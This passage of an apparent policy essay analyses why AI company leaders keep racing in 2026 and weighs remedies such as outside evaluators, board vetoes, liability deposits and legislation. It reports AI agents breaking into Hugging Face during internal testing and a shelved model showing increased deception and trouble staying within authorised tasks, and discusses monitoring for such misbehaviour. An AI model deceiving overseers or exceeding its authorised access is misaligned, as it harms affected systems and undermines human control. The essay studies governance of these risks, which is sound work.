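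This is the clearest example of the "change little" reaction that overconfidence predicts, but it is weak evidence about Altman. The staff who restarted the tests lacked some of the information, and he may have known even less. Inattention or a wish to save money would also explain the missing monitoring. Beyond the poorly secured server, OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

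OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

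### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic doesn't

A week after the disclosure, employees of several frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was missing.

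The letter was an unusual public admission, but its signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted the option to do so, and wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Soares thought the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger.

OpenAI then slowed down alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were behaving as intended. On 7 August, it had also announced that it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*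 (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier company has slowed one of its own models for that reason.

Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls the contrast "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally sounded more cautious. The article adds that neither company was stopping.

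Anthropic responded to the failure of a rival's safeguards with more faith in its own, as an illusion of control predicts. Its response may still have been correct, though METR's later review attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. Race logic could also explain the statement, since a company that doesn't want to slow down alone has a motive to conclude that it doesn't need to.

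### A release, a warning and a call to slow down

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. The day before the release, Altman said that progress on safety would probably set the pace from then on, and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He also said that "it has all gone quite well so far", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

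Three days after the release, Pachocki published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He argued that companies must scale up AI only as fast as their confidence in its safety allows, and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also thought the need to build defences against dangerous AI was a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular.

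On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. It said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it didn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The company was calling for restraint while working towards the development that many safety researchers fear most. Its leaders might do this because they are caught in a race, or because they want credit for caution without giving anything up.

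Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the following weekend, a month after his company had said it didn't need to pause. He wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

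Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. Slowing the industry would require other companies and the help of democratic governments, and slowing the world would also require authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and Axios later reported that Hassabis had also backed the call. In these responses, none of the three men committed to slowing his own company.

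The US government was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model hadn't met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

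### What did restraint cost?

OpenAI gave up time, computing power and possible sales. Even two weeks matters to a company whose lead over its nearest rival may also be only weeks. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so with a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of that work. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and the company later withheld a model it could have sold.

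The investigation cost much less. Experts estimated that the computing power alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At July's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $15 million in under 90 minutes. The delays probably cost OpenAI far more, but it hasn't published a figure.

Some of this restraint also served the company's interests. A second break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors before OpenAI's expected share sale. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product. Even without any fear of extinction, these motives could explain why OpenAI repaired its systems and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They are a weaker explanation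 for why it held back its largest run to gather more evidence about alignment, though a cautious company might do that for commercial reasons too.

It is harder to identify what Anthropic has given up. Amodei wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but says that Anthropic sometimes declines to make short-term sacrifices and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. Letting in outside evaluators takes away some of its secrecy and exposes it to criticism, but doesn't by itself slow the company down.

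### Did they support rules that would bind everyone?

A leader who refuses to slow down only because his rivals won't should welcome a rule that restrains them all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and prominent critic of the industry, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. Pachocki, however, wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced in part by outside auditors.

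Race logic doesn't explain such lobbying well, because an audit law would apply to OpenAI's rivals too. A company might still oppose a particular bill because of its details, or prefer one national law to many state ones. OpenAI's public position also became firmer during the autumn. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, supported government action on pacing but left concrete proposals for later. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

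Critics make a different accusation against Amodei, that he puts Anthropic's interests first. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that evaluators without government power behind them will come under the company's influence. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

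A slowdown could help Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning, keep its lead. But it would also constrain Anthropic, and parts of Amodei's plan would increase the company's legal exposure. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. As with the warnings, a benefit to Anthropic wouldn't show that Amodei is insincere.

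### Which predictions held?

Race logic predicted more of what the leaders did than the other explanations. Anthropic's safety policy, its June offer, the employees' letter and most of Amodei's plan all make a slowdown depend on what others do. OpenAI's pause and its shelved model are exceptions. They count against a strict version of race logic, in which a leader never lets a rival get ahead, but a leader who thought he could lose a few weeks without falling too far behind might have done the same.

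The evidence that leaders were overconfident is mixed. Anthropic's August statement matched the prediction, but a month later Amodei was asking for a slower pace. OpenAI held back its own models, which an overconfident leader wouldn't be expected to do. Yet a leader can take a warning seriously, add safeguards and then trust them too much. OpenAI confirmed Astra's critical rating, then released it two days later because the company judged the new safeguards good enough. Whether that judgment was overconfident can only be determined from how well the safeguards perform.

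Altman is the hardest case for the low-estimate explanation. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, he still called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low", even though his company was already changing course. The explanation still holds if he had raised his estimate of the odds of smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks, rather than of extinction. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still pause training because his models keep breaking into computer systems.

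Simple insincerity doesn't explain Altman's and Amodei's behavior well, because OpenAI accepted real delays and Amodei supported rules that could hurt his company. Karpf's weaker claim, that commercial ambition can outweigh a sincere fear, is harder to dismiss, because both men's companies kept building and preparing to sell shares. The evidence on Musk and Hassabis is thinner. They supported a slowdown mostly through statements, which a leader could make whether he was waiting for his rivals to slow down or didn't mean it.

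A verifiable joint pause would separate them much better, but by December 2026 nobody had been able to offer the leaders one.

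## Which remedies fit which explanation?

Each explanation of the leaders' conduct calls for a different remedy, and the evidence for some of these remedies is thin. A verifiable joint pause would free a leader who feels trapped in a race. It would do much less to change the conduct of a leader who overrates his own safeguards, because he would see little reason to pause and would want to resume as soon as he could.

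### Does the record of past projects correct overconfidence?

Showing founders how similar projects turned out, an obvious remedy for overrating their chances, can make the problem worse. *Biased Calibration Exacerbating Instead of Mitigating Entrepreneurial Overplacement with Reference Values* (Blaseg and Schwienbacher, 2024) used data on how 971 entrepreneurs planned their projects, and found that their overplacement, the belief that they were better than others, grew after they saw such results. In theory, founders overplace themselves partly because they know little about others, so the results should have made them more realistic.

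This is a single study of founders raising money through crowdfunding, where the stakes are tiny compared with those in AI. But its result matches that of the study of small firms in Utah, where reminding owners of their own forecasting errors didn't help either.

Nobody can show an AI leader how past attempts at superintelligence turned out, because there haven't been any. He could still study how often safeguards have failed at AI companies. If he reacted as the entrepreneurs did, he would take a rival's failure as a sign that he is more careful. Anthropic may have done this when it said, after OpenAI's break-in, that it didn't need to pause.

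In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulation, founders failed much less often when they knew their own skill more accurately. For an AI leader, this suggests having someone else test his company's work, which is also the natural remedy for an illusion of control.

### Can outside evaluators correct a false sense of control?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can still demand redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether under the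 terms of an earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

The results so far are mixed. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's view of its own position because it thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A leader with an illusion of control would need that kind of correction. But readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

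A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information could help other companies develop AI faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said her reasoning strengthened concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. Her reason could also be a good safety argument, since a faster race might be more dangerous for everyone, but either way competition limits how much outsiders can reveal.

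Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than his promise suggested:

- Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether it gets more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.
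- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms, which also say that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

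The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worth having but falls short of Altman's commitment.

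METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This search could measure an illusion of control quite directly. If METR finds a lot, OpenAI had less control than it thought. If METR finds little, OpenAI's confidence may be justified, or METR may have missed the same misbehaviour.

Evaluators can also lose their independence. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it audited before Enron collapsed. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of influence, but its evaluators could still be tempted by better-paid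 jobs. Companies can also refuse voluntary testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to give its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

Even an independent evaluator with full access can only tell a leader that he is wrong, and the leader still decides how to respond.

### Who should be able to say no?

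If selection explains the leaders' conduct, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and taking the decision away from him is more useful than arguing with him. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful project has a 58% chance of going ahead if any one of five people can launch it, but about a 3% chance if three of the five must agree. Giving each of them a veto would reduce the chance further, but a project as beneficial as this one is harmful would then have a 58% chance of being blocked.

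A vote among five people helps much less if they tend to make the same errors, for instance because they all hope to profit from the same product.

A company's board of directors is supposed to provide this check. OpenAI's board looked unusually well placed to do so, because it belonged to a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity and not to investors. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

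The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision badly, and a board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. But many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success, which would also give them a reason to resist a board that cancelled an important model. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

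Even if a board wins, it controls only one company. If Altman had moved to Microsoft with most of his staff, the work would have continued there under a board with no special duty to humanity. The curse works between companies as well as within them, so the remedy has to cover every company. A government can do this by licensing advanced models or blocking their release, and its officials can include people who stayed out of the industry because they thought it too dangerous.

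In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Their letter also asked for mandatory independent audits, since companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. A regulator can also be too optimistic, and its mistake would then apply to every company at once.

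### Can liability make leaders count the harm to others?

A selfish leader ignores almost all of the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people. Economists usually deal with an externality by making whoever causes it pay. In his model, with two companies racing to launch AGI, Tan adds a penalty, *P*, that only the company that launches would pay, and only if its AGI turned out to be unsafe. If the winner takes everything, a company then wants to go first only when the prize is worth more than

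[*I* + (1 − π)*P*]/π,

where *I* is again the launch cost and π the probability of safety. The penalty doesn't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does, because the other company doesn't pay it.

In the earlier example, with a launch cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe that cost each company 100, each company wanted to go first for any prize above 1.25. For the two companies together, a launch is worthwhile only for a prize above 51.25, because a catastrophe costs them 200 in total. A penalty of 200 raises each company's threshold from 1.25 to 51.25, which matches Tan's rule that liability should be 2*D*, or twice what a catastrophe costs each company. Smaller penalties raise the threshold less, to 26.25 for a penalty of 100 and 3.75 for a penalty of 10.

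Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so Tan wants companies to pay a deposit before they launch. An independent custodian would hold the deposit and return it after a safe launch. A company that launched without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit even if nothing went wrong.

This design has two advantages that Tan doesn't mention. It requires a smaller deposit, because the certain loss of 40 deters a company as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. It also works better on overconfident leaders. A leader who believes his AGI is 99% safe expects a penalty of 200 to cost him only 2, so he would go first for any prize above about 3. If he were sure to lose 40, he would need a prize of more than 41.

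The sums are still impossibly large. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. Tan accepts that no company or country could deposit even 2*D*, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive. The scheme also needs a trustworthy safety certificate, and nobody yet knows how to certify a superintelligence. A leader who expects the winner to dominate the world might also consider the deposit worth paying.

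### Can sharing the prize or limiting everyone stop the race?

Liability makes launching more expensive, but it doesn't change the prize for winning. Tan therefore also considers a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will share the benefits of AGI with the loser. The table uses the same example, without any penalty.

| Loser's share of the prize | Prize needed before a company wants to go first |
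|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 48.8% | 51.25 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

In this example, giving away a quarter of the prize barely slows the race. The split has to be almost equal before the companies wait as long as their joint interest requires. Leaders would find it hard to promise such a split credibly, and a contract can divide profits more easily than fame or power. With an equal split, each company would also prefer the other to go first, so a safe and useful AGI might arrive late. Tan thinks the world could recover from such a delay, but people could die waiting for a cure.

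Sharing the prize also fails if the leader is racing for safety rather than profit. A large enough saviour premium makes him want to launch first even if the prize is worthless, so an equal split wouldn't stop him. He needs evidence about how safe each company is, or a limit that his rival must also obey.

A joint limit needs verification, such as monitoring of computing hardware and independent audits. Evaluators inside companies could supply some of it, and Amodei has called them the key step toward verifiable commitments to slow down. Tan argues that countries or companies should combine verification with prize-sharing, so that a player who sees a rival about to win would lose less by letting it win. His model supports that combination in theory, but nobody has tried it in an AI race.

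### Which remedies would the American bills provide?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They therefore combine outside judgement with a government veto. The table shows how they differ.

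| Bill | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against other people, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | A licence, because every advanced model would need approval before release | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

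The SAFE AI Act would use the most remedies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning. The Act's liability would also apply only after the harm, so unlike Tan's deposit, it couldn't punish anyone for an extinction. A regulator that licensed only releases would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

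The bills' prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote by mid-September. The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), had supporters from both parties and aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards for audits and incident reports. But none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. Meanwhile, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

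The companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The following month, Amodei publicly proposed audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may have drafted what it thought Congress would pass, but either way the draft is a reason not to let companies choose their own remedy.

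### What if the diagnosis is wrong?

Suppose METR convinced a leader that his AGI and his rival's each had a 40% chance of being safe, rather than 80%. If he expected the rival to launch anyway, the prize he needed before going first would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5. He would understand the danger much better but would probably still race. If he thought the bad news applied mainly to his rival, he would be even more eager to go first. Better estimates would also not stop a leader gambling on a longer life, unless they put the risk above the level he would accept.

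A treaty has the opposite weakness. It could release leaders who are afraid and feel trapped, but someone who considers the danger negligible would see it as a restriction with no benefit. He would lobby against it, look for loopholes, and press for its repeal if nothing went wrong. If the sceptic were a president, his country might never sign.

Government power to block a model depends less on which explanation is right, because it works on overconfident leaders, trapped leaders and gamblers alike. But it requires officials who recognise the danger and are willing to act, and it applies only within the country's borders, so a leader who says he is racing China could fully obey an American licensing law and still believe it had made the world less safe.
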